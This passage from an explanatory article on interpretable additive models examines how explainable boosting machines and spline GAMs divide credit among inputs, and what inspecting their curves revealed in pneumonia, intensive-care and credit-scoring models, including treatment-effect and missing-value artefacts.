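These scores only rank the algorithms against one another, so 53.8 does not mean that FLAM got about half of each curve right. The gap between EBMs and splines is small overall but varies by dataset. EBMs were far ahead on the pneumonia data, with 40.0 to the splines' 3.6, but behind on the intensive-care data, with 61.2 to 72.7.

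Chang and colleagues nevertheless recommend tree-based GAMs, based on summed ranks across six properties, including accuracy, use of many inputs and anomaly detection. The recommendation makes sense for finding recording faults in a large dataset but is less convincing for learning the true shape of a risk curve. The comparison also left out small datasets, where smoothing might help most.

A smooth curve can hide an artefact in the records, and a jagged curve can introduce a false one. An analyst can fit both with little effort and look at where they disagree. Checking the records can then settle some of the disagreements. For example, if the drop at a PF ratio of 332 comes from missing values filled in with the average, a count of patients by PF ratio should show a spike there.

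### Penalising overlapping curves

One remedy is to make the algorithm avoid overlapping contributions. Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training of neural additive models. For $p$ inputs, it is the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair:

$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j)\big)\right|$$

Training then minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda R$, where the analyst chooses $\lambda$. The penalty would rule out $3x + 2z$, whose two contributions are perfectly negatively correlated, and the even split that an EBM tends to produce, leaving $x$ alone or $-z$ alone.

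Siems and colleagues trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without it on California house-price data. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households were large and mostly cancelled each other out. With it, both were small, while the curve for median income, which overlaps little with other inputs, hardly changed. The typical error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues describe accuracy as high in both cases, but many users would notice an increase of that size.

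The penalty replaces one kind of ambiguity with another. For overlapping pairs such as latitude and longitude, some training runs gave most of the credit to one input and some to the other. When one input was an exact copy of another, the choice was arbitrary. The penalty could therefore flatten the curve for race and hide the effect elsewhere in the model, as the sparse EBM did on the COMPAS data. Siems and colleagues leave the effect on fairness to future work.

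Zhang and colleagues also object that the penalty measures only linear correlation, so contributions can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. In their example, raising $\lambda$ steadily reduced the correlation between two curves, but it was still hard to tell what each input contributed on its own.

### Sets of equally good models

An analyst can examine all the models that predict about as well as the best one instead of choosing among them. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to approximate this set for GAMs with binned inputs.

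Such a GAM is a list of heights, one for each step of each curve, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per step. The good models, for instance those whose loss is at most 1% above the minimum, form a region around the best model. The program looks for the largest ellipsoid that fits almost entirely inside this region. This makes questions about the whole set quick to answer, because searching an ellipsoid is a well-understood problem.

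In a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was the most important input in every good model, so its top ranking did not depend on the choice of model. The curve for blood pressure had a jump near 60. When the researchers asked for a curve that only falls, the program found one among the good models in 0.04 seconds, so the jump was not necessary for a good model. They also specified two shapes without a jump, but neither belonged to a good model, and the nearest curves from good models still had a small step.

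Zhong and colleagues then returned to the drop in the PF ratio curve, which appeared near 330 in their model. Of the 10,000 good models they sampled, 7,012 had a downward jump at that point, and some of the others had an upward jump. Their explanation is that the step contained only 0.012% of the patients, so it could be placed almost anywhere with little effect on the model's fit.

That is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' explanation. In a dataset of 24,508 patients, 0.012% is about three people, but filling in missing values should have put a large group at exactly 332. The two teams may have prepared or binned the data differently. The best-known part of this curve will have two incompatible explanations until someone counts the patients at that value in both versions of the data.

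The figure of 7,012 is also not a 70% probability that the drop is real, because it depends on how much extra loss the analyst tolerates, where the steps begin and end, and how the program samples the set. All the models learn from the same records, so a recording fault can appear in every one.

Zhang and colleagues favour showing experts several models, since an expert may know which inputs could plausibly cause the outcome. This takes more of the expert's time, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how a person could take in so many models. It also lets an organisation choose the most convenient graphs. For example, a lender could pick a model with a flat curve for a sensitive input and truthfully report that the model is as accurate as the others.

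### Importance for groups of inputs

Some conclusions hold however the algorithm divides the credit. The usual measure of an input's importance is the average absolute size of its contribution. Bosschieter and colleagues extend this to a group $G$ by adding the contributions before taking the absolute value, and then averaging over the $n$ people in the training data:

$$I_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{tj})\right|$$

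Suppose the patients in the age example are on average one decade away from the mean age. Age and birth year then have importances of 1 and 0 in the model $x$, 0 and 1 in $-z$, and 3 and 2 in $3x + 2z$. The importance of the two features as a group is 1 in all three models.

Bosschieter and colleagues applied the measure to a study of depressive symptoms, with 1,396 visits by 521 young people. They sorted the EBM's 154 inputs into nine groups. The most important group covered life events and trauma, although only five of its inputs ranked among the top twenty individually. Five of the nine groups were more important than any single input. A researcher who looked only at single inputs could have discarded many of the life events as unimportant.

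In a second study, of 105,336 hip replacement patients, the inputs describing a patient's community were together about eight times as important as race in predicting death within 90 days. This comparison is less secure because the EBM can divide credit differently between groups as well as within them. Race and neighbourhood are correlated in the United States, so the ratio depends partly on how the EBM divided their shared signal. A group's importance also gives only the size of its effect, without a curve that a reader could check for a faulty dip or jump.

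### Separating pairwise terms from single curves

The purification rule of Lengerich and colleagues settles a different ambiguity, which is how to divide an effect between single-input curves and heat maps. For a model that outputs 1 for patients with either kidney disease or cancer, the rule gives the same two curves as for the earlier model that required both. The heat map has the same values with the signs reversed, and the constant rises from 0.25 to 0.75. A reader who looks only at the two curves therefore cannot tell whether the model requires both diseases or either one.

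The rule moves credit between a heat map and the curves beside it, but it gives no way to choose between two overlapping single curves. It would leave $x$, $-z$ and $3x + 2z$ as they are, since none has a heat map. Its result is unique only if the inputs are not exact functions of each other. In models of the COMPAS data, as with the blood urea curve, the strength of the single-input effects changed with the estimate of how common each combination of inputs is.

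### Whether curves survive retraining

When organisations regularly retrain their models, these ambiguities show up as graphs that change from one version to the next. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, measure this change by squaring the difference between each term's old and new contributions, summing over the terms and averaging over the policyholders. If a program replaced the model $x$ with $3x + 2z$, a person one decade older than average would add $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ to the measure before averaging, even though nobody's prediction had changed.

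Each kind of model was trained on part of the data from three public car-insurance datasets, then retrained with more of it to see how much its curves changed. On the Belgian data, with 163,212 policyholders, linear models had the most stable curves for all three outcomes, splines had the least stable, and EBMs were in between. Much of the instability came from ranges with few observations, such as very old cars. In the EBM for claim frequency, most of the pairwise terms that contributed heavily to the instability appeared in only one of the two versions. For some customers, the curves changed a lot but the price stayed similar, because the changes offset each other.

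The experiment probably understates the problem for models trained on separate samples, because the second training set contained all of the first. Stable curves are also not necessarily accurate. A linear model's curves are stable partly because they must be straight lines, and the linear models were on average the least accurate on the Belgian data.

Côté and Côté tried starting the new model from the old model's predictions, so that it learned only corrections. This roughly halved the instability of EBMs in eight of nine cases and usually worsened the fit by less than 1%. The method makes updates easier to review but carries over any fault in the old curves, so an insurer would need to inspect those curves first.

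## What inspection found in medical models

The best-known case of a reader catching a dangerous pattern in a medical model dates from the mid-1990s. A project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center aimed to cut hospital costs by identifying pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. The researchers planned a clinical trial in which a model would estimate each patient's risk of dying, and doctors would admit the high-risk patients and send the low-risk ones home.

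### The asthma rule and the withheld network

The researchers trained several kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia who were inpatients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% died. One model was a rule learner, a program that writes if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how it worked. The learner generated many plausible rules, such as one that put patients with a systolic blood pressure below 60 at high risk. A second program then chose among the rules according to how serious each kind of mistake would be. The doctors wanted a low-risk group in which only about 1% of patients died. One set of rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in that group, and 15 of them died.

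Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real because asthmatics notice breathing trouble early, reach a doctor sooner and receive aggressive treatment.

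The project had also trained a neural network on these records. It was the most accurate model, but nobody could read what it had learned. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers could have repaired the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatics. They decided not to use the network because it might contain similar patterns they did not know about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have survived more often because of extra care. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

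Withholding the network probably reduced accuracy only slightly. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) had eight methods each select a given share of patients as likely survivors. For any share between 10% and 60%, the death rates among the selected patients differed by no more than one percentage point between methods.

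The benefit is harder to measure, because the network was never used in a patient's care. The researchers inferred from the rule learner that the network had also learned the asthma pattern. That is very likely, but neither of Caruana's accounts describes a direct test, such as switching asthma from "no" to "yes" and comparing the network's predictions. The model was also meant for doctors who were unsure where to treat a patient, and the project's own doctors already considered asthma dangerous. The rule gave the researchers a good reason for caution, but nobody knows how many asthmatics the network would have harmed.

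### How effective treatment hides a risk

A model trained on hospital records learns how patients fared with the treatment they received. Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die with ordinary care, compared with 10% of other patients, and intensive care lowers the asthmatics' death rate to 8%. The other patients all receive ordinary care. The table uses these invented numbers to show what a model would learn.

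| Asthmatics who get intensive care | Recorded death rate of asthmatics | Effect of asthma in the model (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | +0.81 |
| Half | 14% | +0.38 |
| All | 8% | −0.25 |

When all asthmatics get intensive care, the graph shows asthma lowering the risk of death, and a doctor who looks at it is likely to notice the error. When half of them do, the graph shows asthma raising the risk, as expected, so it looks plausible. Yet the model predicts a 14% risk for asthmatics, although 20% would die if all of them got ordinary care. A doctor is unlikely to notice this underestimate from the graph. The reversed patterns that readers catch may therefore be extreme cases of a more common problem.

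Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not expose the error either, because those patients received the same care. The low death rate among the 1,521 test patients has this weakness, as Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out in 1995. Their records covered only inpatients, so any model trained on them relies on the assumption that people who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. They planned to check this assumption with data from a second study, which included patients treated at home.

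Since every patient in the records was in hospital, admission alone cannot explain why the asthmatics died less often. Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, but in the 2017 account the doctors mentioned this only as a possibility. Another explanation that would fit the records is that hospitals admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia but other people only when they were seriously ill, so the asthmatics in the data were less ill to begin with. The laboratory results in the model would account for some of that difference but probably not all of it. Under either explanation, the low death rate is a poor guide to what would happen to an asthmatic who was sent home.

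Such a pattern is spurious. It improves predictions on the training data, but it comes from how hospitals treated, recorded or selected patients, and it misleads people who act on it. The same pattern can be useful for another purpose. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under current care should leave the asthma effect in the model.

### What the 2015 model added

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia records with a GAM that had 46 single-input curves and ten pairwise terms. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Its asthma graph showed a lower predicted risk, a pattern the project had known about for two decades. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which raised new suspicions. The researchers thought these patients might get earlier and more aggressive care, and proposed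 removing or redrawing the two graphs if further investigation supported this.

A decade later, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues analysed the same records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) and found all three patterns again with every type of model they used.

| Condition | Before 2015 | In 2015 | Odds of death in the 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
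| Asthma | Known from the rule learner | Found again | 20% lower |
| Chest pain | Not recognised | Suspected treatment effect | More than 30% lower |
| Chronic lung disease | Not recognised | Suspected treatment effect | 18% lower |

The later analysis confirms that the patterns are in the records and do not come from one particular algorithm. Because it compares the patients' deaths and not the care they received, it does not confirm what caused the patterns.

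The explanation for chest pain has another weakness. Caruana and colleagues list the input as a history of chest pain, but Cooper and colleagues list it as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If both labels refer to the same column, as the similar lists of 46 inputs suggest, the pain may be a symptom of the current illness. It would then be weak evidence of an earlier condition that led doctors to give the patient extra attention.

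The label for blood pressure also differs. The 1997 list and the 2025 analysis call it systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. The 2015 list calls it diastolic pressure, the lower number, and the discussion compares the curve with the normal diastolic range. If the 2015 label is wrong, readers were judging an exact graph against the wrong normal range.

In talks, Caruana has named other conditions that appear to lower the risk in these data. The 2017 account mentions heart disease but not chronic lung disease. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, his slides from about 2022, adds an obstructed airway and describes treatment effects as ubiquitous in medical data. The 2015 study used old records, and the paper reports no use of the model on patients.

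### Drops in risk at treatment thresholds

Chang and colleagues suspected that the dips in their blood pressure curve came from treatments that doctors start at round-number thresholds. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight versions of this process, pairing each of four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of the threshold. Strict use could produce a jump in the risk curve, which became a hump when the threshold was used loosely.

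They also wrote a program that searches an EBM's curves for jumps and humps. To test for a jump, it replaces the step with a sloping line and measures how much worse the model fits the outcomes. To find a hump, it looks for the point where a curve stops rising and begins to fall. It ignores valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle with higher risk on either side.

The researchers applied the method to three databases from the intensive care units of one US hospital, which together cover about three decades. One of the clearest results concerned blood sodium, which is normally 135 to 145 mEq/L. In all three databases, the risk of death rose as sodium passed 145 but began to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The most recent database, which also recorded treatments, showed that doctors gave more water and electrolytes once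 sodium reached about 150.

Chang and colleagues had no such treatment records for the dips in their blood pressure curve. The matching change in treatment makes the explanation for sodium much more credible than the sodium curve alone would.

The evidence for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, is more mixed. In the newest database, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The second jump fits the falling risk, but the first comes at the start of the highest-risk range. Very high creatinine is also common in people with long-standing kidney failure, who may be in intensive care for a less serious reason than people whose kidneys have just failed.

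Some patterns faded over the years. The rise in risk with blood urea became much smaller, and jumps at the ages of 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, but the jump at 80 remained. Lengerich and colleagues think better clinical practice probably explains this. But the newest database contains three times as many hospital stays as the oldest, and a larger sample can make a curve smoother by itself. The mix of patients may also have changed.

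If treatment explains the fall in risk at a sodium level of 150, patients slightly below that level might also benefit from treatment. To find out, a hospital would have to treat some of them earlier and compare the outcomes. The researchers worked only with existing records and say prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, are needed to establish cause. Their finding gives doctors a reason to re-examine the treatment threshold, but is not yet enough to set a new one.

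### What stands in for a missing measurement

Other spurious patterns come from the way hospitals record data, such as the zeros that stand for normal or missing heart rates in the pneumonia records. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the curve adds 0.22 to the log-odds of death for heart rates between 38 and 125, a range with no patients in the data, and subtracts 0.04 for a recorded zero. The model would therefore predict about 30% higher odds of death for a patient with a healthy rate of 80 if a nurse entered the real number instead of following the old practice of entering zero.

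The model can keep predicting well as long as every hospital uses the old coding. It becomes dangerous when someone connects it to a monitor that sends actual heart rates. Chen and colleagues write that earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. However, Cooper and colleagues had explained the coding in a footnote in 1997, and their table gives the normal range for heart rate as anything up to 124, which matches the upper end of the gap. The graph made the coding's consequence for predictions hard to overlook.

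Filling the gaps with an average causes a different problem by mixing unmeasured patients with measured ones. Chang and colleagues had attributed the drop in the PF ratio curve to missing values. Chen and colleagues counted the patients behind the drop, and in their version of the intensive-care data, 60% of patients had no measurement and had been given the average of 323.6. This strongly supports the missing-value explanation for that version, but it doesn't explain why Zhong and colleagues found only about three patients in the step.

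Chen and colleagues also explain why these patients were healthier. A doctor can pinch a patient's fingertip and, if the colour returns quickly, may assume that the blood carries enough oxygen and skip the measurement. The model puts patients with a measured ratio close to 323 at risk, because their lungs work poorly but they get the same reassuring score as the unmeasured patients. Redrawing the curve would not help, since no single height at that point is right for both groups.

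More advanced ways of filling gaps can make the fault harder to see. The researchers tried two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements. Values near 1,000 would have been realistic for most of the unmeasured patients, but both methods filled in lower ones. This reduced the predicted risk of ill patients over a wide range of values, from 0 to about 800. A curve that is too low over most of its length may look entirely normal because it lacks the narrow drop at the average that would attract attention.

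Because an EBM's curves average zero, the height of the missing-value bin gives a quick check on why values are missing. If they are missing purely by chance, the patients in that bin should have average risk, and the height $\theta$ should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues divide it by its standard error,

$$z = \frac{\theta}{SE(\theta)}$$

and treat a large positive or negative result as evidence against chance. In simulated data with 20% of ages missing, the test raised a false alarm in 0.5% of datasets, compared with 7% for a standard test. When the missing ages did depend on other inputs, it detected this in 88.5% of datasets, while the standard test did so in all of them. A height near zero is also no proof of chance, because a group with a systematic reason for missing values can happen to have average risk.

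Chen and colleagues also trained EBMs to predict which measurements would be missing. The model for sodium was almost perfect, mainly because patients without a bilirubin result often had no sodium result either. The reverse relationship was much weaker. They point out that a comprehensive blood panel includes both tests, while a basic panel includes only sodium. This explanation is more convincing than many offered for curves, because it accounts for the difference between the two directions.

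The researchers then automated the search for suspicious averages. Their program looks for unusually sharp bends in the curves and checks whether one falls at the input's average. It flagged four of the 13 continuous inputs in the intensive-care data. One was heart rate, where the researchers had missed the small spike when they looked at the graph, even though they knew what kind of fault to look for.

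Some recording faults leave neither a gap nor an obvious spike. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) gives the example of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for a completely unresponsive patient to 15 for a responsive one. Staff cannot score a heavily sedated patient accurately and should record that, but some enter 3 and others enter 15. Both scores also occur for genuine reasons, so a large group of patients at either end would not look strange. Recording practice can differ between units and change over time, so a curve that is reasonable in one hospital could be misleading in another.

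These studies identify faults by analysing existing data. They give good reasons to expect harm if a hospital used the models, but they do not measure harm to patients or show that a correction improved anyone's care.

### Eighteen terms out of 4,456

The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to inspect them all. Caruana and colleagues also built a much larger model to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It had 3,956 inputs and 500 pairwise terms. They trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Its AUC was 0.783, practically the same as that of boosted trees without the additive restriction.

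The researchers picked three patients instead of trying to examine the whole model, and showed the six terms that increased each one's risk the most. The first patient had a predicted risk of 93%. Four of the six terms counted this patient's hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. The other two were the amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug. The four counts overlap heavily, so how the model divides the risk among them is probably somewhat arbitrary.

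The six contributions add up to 1.49, but moving from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to this patient's 93% requires a total of 4.95. About 70% of the net increase therefore came from terms that the researchers did not show. They acknowledge that six terms do not fully explain the prediction, and suggest that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. That many terms would be far easier to review than 4,456, but still a lot for a doctor to read before discharging someone.

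The commentary on the patients also shows how easily readers can make mistakes. It describes a term labelled "malignant adenomatous neoplasm", a cancer, as a benign tumour. For another patient, it says that contributions of more than 1.5 triple the odds of readmission, but they multiply the odds by about 4.5.

In the readmission model, a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. The researchers explain that many of these frequent visitors are dialysis patients who come once or twice a week and receive regular care. They do not report removing any term as dangerous, and their results cover only past admissions. The study shows that people can display parts of a very large model, but it offers little evidence that they can find its faults.

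### The Münster inspection

In 2022, a team at the University Hospital Münster in Germany built an EBM and kept it small enough to read from start to finish. It predicted whether a patient leaving intensive care would return or die within three days. The data covered 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, and 5.7% of them were followed by one of these outcomes. A program selected 80 single-input curves and five pairwise terms from 1,423 inputs.

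Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 terms in four hours, just under three minutes per term. One physician worked in the intensive care units and the other was responsible for the data systems. They had agreed beforehand on four problems to look for. A term could have more than one of these, so the columns below add up to more than 85.

| Problem | Terms with the problem | Of these, removed |
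|---|---|---|
| Repeats a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects an artefact in how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has no clear interpretation | 17 | 10 |

The team flagged 33 terms, removed 18 and kept the other 15. It aimed to remove a term only if the problem was clear and affected a considerable number of patients. Many curves were borderline, and the team expects that other researchers would have made different choices.

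The most convincing finding involved a blood-clotting test, the partial thromboplastin time. The histograms below its curves showed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The curves came from older data and no longer applied to new results, so the team removed all five terms that used the test. Nobody had raised this problem before the inspection, and the physicians could recognise it as a fault in the records without guessing how a disease or treatment affects the risk.

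The team flagged no disparities, which is only weak evidence that the model treated groups fairly. Sex was an available input, but the selection program had left it out, so the team had no curve for sex to examine. Other inputs could still reflect differences between men and women. The researchers warn that automatic selection may have removed inputs that would have helped them notice such problems.

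The team removed all five pairwise terms because it could not work out their clinical meaning, even though they were the model's five most important terms and together accounted for about 14% of the total importance. One combined the number of constipation drugs with the white blood cell count. The physicians could read its heat map but did not know what to conclude from it.

The physicians found it unnatural to judge one measurement at a time because they normally consider a patient's whole history. An earlier test with twelve doctors had found similar obstacles to reading such curves. The team also noticed its members making up explanations without clear evidence and trusting the algorithm more when a curve was hard to interpret.

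Caruana and colleagues suggest, for example, that a jump in risk at age 67 in one of their pneumonia curves might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They may be right, but a plausible explanation can be enough to make a reader accept a faulty curve during a three-minute inspection.

The study's statements about accuracy appear to conflict because they compare the final model with different earlier versions. ROC-AUC in the table is the same measure as the AUC used above. PR-AUC summarises what share of the patients flagged by a model actually return or die, across all cut-offs. Random guessing would score about 0.06 on this measure. The ± figures show how much the results varied between five splits of the data.

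| Version | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 single-input curves | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| The 80 selected curves | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| The 80 curves and five pairwise terms | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| After inspection, 67 curves | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

The final model had a higher PR-AUC and ROC-AUC than the 85-term model that the team inspected. The study's claim that inspection improved performance is based on this comparison. The final model had a lower PR-AUC but a higher ROC-AUC than the model that used all 1,423 curves, as is also reported in the study.

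Comparing the 80 selected curves with the final 67 is a better test of the physicians' judgement, because neither version has pairwise terms. Removing 13 curves lowered PR-AUC from 0.130 to 0.119 and left ROC-AUC almost unchanged. Given the variation between splits, the drop in PR-AUC could easily be chance. The improvement over the 85-term model seems to come from dropping the pairwise terms, which a program could have recommended by comparing the two scores.

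Accuracy is a limited test of whether the removals were right. The hold-out patients were treated in the same hospital, so removing a spurious treatment effect could make the predictions for them worse even if it made the model safer to use. The researchers also tested their choice of inputs on data from a US hospital, but they retrained the model there, so this did not test the curves that the physicians had approved. They did not use the model on patients or check whether any of the removals would have prevented harm.

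### Recent studies of explainable boosting machines

Many medical papers have since used EBMs, often arguing that doctors can inspect them. *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* (2026) argues that the curves let clinicians see what each input contributes and that such models may face fewer regulatory hurdles. *Accuracy is not enough* (2025), a study of sepsis in an emergency department, compares an EBM with four other models on existing data and says the EBM's shape functions provide security and transparency.

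These arguments are about what doctors could do with the curves. To judge whether inspection makes a sepsis model safer, we need to know who read the curves, what they flagged and whether they were right. The Münster team recorded the first two, so its study is more useful than a general statement that a model is transparent.

Some researchers try to prevent spurious patterns before they train the model. *Serum Uric Acid as a Biomarker for Incident Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2026), a six-year study in Qatar, left the calendar year out of its main EBM so that the model could not base predictions on changes over time. This removes one likely source of spurious patterns, but other inputs that changed over the same period can still produce them. It also removes the graph for the year, where a reader might have noticed a change in testing or record-keeping, as the Münster physicians did from their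 histograms.

*Pre-Deployment Audit of Actionability and Equity in Severe Tooth Loss Prediction* (2026) trained an EBM on survey data with only 19 inputs and no pairwise terms, to make the model easier to examine before use. Each hypothetical change in a person's circumstances therefore corresponded to a definite change in predicted risk. The additive form makes this calculation exact for the model, but people who made the change might not lower their real risk by that amount, because the curves describe differences between the people in the survey. Similarly, the model trained on the pneumonia records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

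## What inspection found in credit models

Lenders have relied on additive models for decades. A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for income, payment history and other facts, adds them up and compares the total with a cutoff. Most scorecards come from logistic regression, which became the industry standard by the 1990s and is still standard in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

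The curves in a scorecard are usually not straight lines. Developers cut each input into ranges and replace the applicant's value with the weight of evidence for its range:

$$\text{WoE} = \ln\frac{\text{share of all repaying borrowers in the range}}{\text{share of all defaulters in the range}}$$

If a range of incomes contains 20% of the borrowers who repaid and 10% of those who defaulted, its weight of evidence is ln 2, or 0.69. The regression then multiplies all the values for income by a single coefficient. A scorecard is therefore a GAM with coarse steps. Because the steps for each input are calculated separately, the regression can only stretch or flip a curve to allow for the other inputs, while an EBM can also change the curve's shape.

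Lenders lose some accuracy by using scorecards. The same paper cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which models that combine many smaller ones gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites later tests in which EBMs performed about as well as ordinary boosted trees. An EBM might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy and still give the lender a graph for each input.

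### Reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

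A lender can choose its reasons for denying credit by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. The CFPB also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. An additive model suits these comparisons because each factor has its own points. The applicant in this invented example scored 90.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
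|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 | 55 | 50 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 30 | 33 |

The applicant lost the most points on payment history (20) when compared with people who just passed, but on income (25) when compared with everyone. The lender could give either as the main reason.

Overlapping inputs add another arbitrary choice. Suppose the number of credit cards and the total credit limit are near-duplicates that together lower an applicant's score by 24 points. One model might attribute all 24 points to the number of cards, while another attributes 12 to each input and gives every applicant the same score as the first model. If the next two factors lower the score by 20 and 15 points, the number of cards is the main reason in the first model but isn't among the top two in the second. Each ranking accurately describes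 its own model. Pairwise terms create a similar problem because the lender has to decide how to divide a heat map's points between two factors.

Applicants also learn little about the curve from a refusal notice. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If a faulty curve penalised people who had stayed at one address for twenty years, a refused applicant would probably assume they had not stayed long enough. The notice can help applicants find factual errors in their file, but they would need the graph to see that the curve was wrong.

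In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that explanations added afterwards only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check them. The bureau withdrew this circular in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but lenders must still give accurate reasons because the act and the regulation require it.

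### Who reviews a bank's model

Objective experts are supposed to examine a new score before a bank uses it. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on such reviews. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for reviewers with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. It lists interpretability measures and comparison with other models as possible checks on a model's design, but does not call for anyone to read a curve. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still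 act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The OCC (2026) confirms in a later framework for its examiners that the guidance applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, which would include an EBM used for credit scoring.

So US rules favour models that reviewers can read, but they do not require the kind of inspection that the Münster physicians carried out.

### Codes in the FICO home-equity data

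Much public research on readable credit models uses data that the scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning. The 10,459 records come from homeowners who applied for a credit line secured on their house. Models use 23 inputs to predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

Three negative numbers in the data are codes: −9 means there was no credit record, −8 means the record had no usable entries, and −7 means a condition was not met. In the column for months since the latest late payment, for example, −7 marks applicants with no late payment.

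A program that treats −7 as an ordinary number places applicants who have never paid late just below 0, next to those who paid late this month. Risk should fall as a late payment recedes into the past, but a straight line that slopes down accordingly gives applicants who have never paid late a higher risk than those who have just done so. A monotone constraint, which is meant to keep the model sensible by allowing a curve to move in only one direction, causes a similar problem. If risk may only fall as the months increase, the model must give applicants who have never paid late at least as much risk as those who paid late this month.

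An unconstrained EBM can split between −7 and 0 and assign the code −7 its own low risk. Its graph then has a sharp jump at the left edge, which looks strange but is correct. A reviewer who does not know the codes could make the model worse by smoothing out the jump. The remedy is to give each code its own bin and apply the constraint only to actual month counts.

The code −9 causes a fault that is harder to see. It fills all 23 columns in 588 records. The 23 contributions for −9 almost always occur together, so the data determine their sum but barely constrain the individual values. Suppose that having no credit record doubles the odds of default, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds. If the EBM spread this evenly, each of the 23 graphs would show only 0.03, which a reader could easily miss. A refusal notice based on the separate factors could also list several unrelated items when the real reason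 is that the lender found no credit record.

FICO documented the codes, so anyone who reads the documentation can anticipate these faults. The faults would harm borrowers if a lender used such a model, but the competition entries were not used to decide real loans.

### Monotone models and work by bank researchers

Lenders often want monotone curves because a model that lowers predicted risk after a fifth missed payment would be hard to defend to an applicant with four. Such dips can appear when few borrowers have missed that many payments, and a monotonicity constraint prevents them without anyone having to spot them.

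In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues at JPMorgan measured how this affects accuracy on eight public datasets, including the FICO data, loans from the online lender LendingClub and two sets of company bankruptcies. Their monotone GAM was an additive risk model, a type that a team including Cynthia Rudin had developed for lending. They also tested a two-layer version, which first combines related inputs into partial scores.

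The table gives each model's average rank among the eight versions tested, where 1 is best. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed default rates. The middle column shows the typical difference in AUC from the one-layer monotone GAM.

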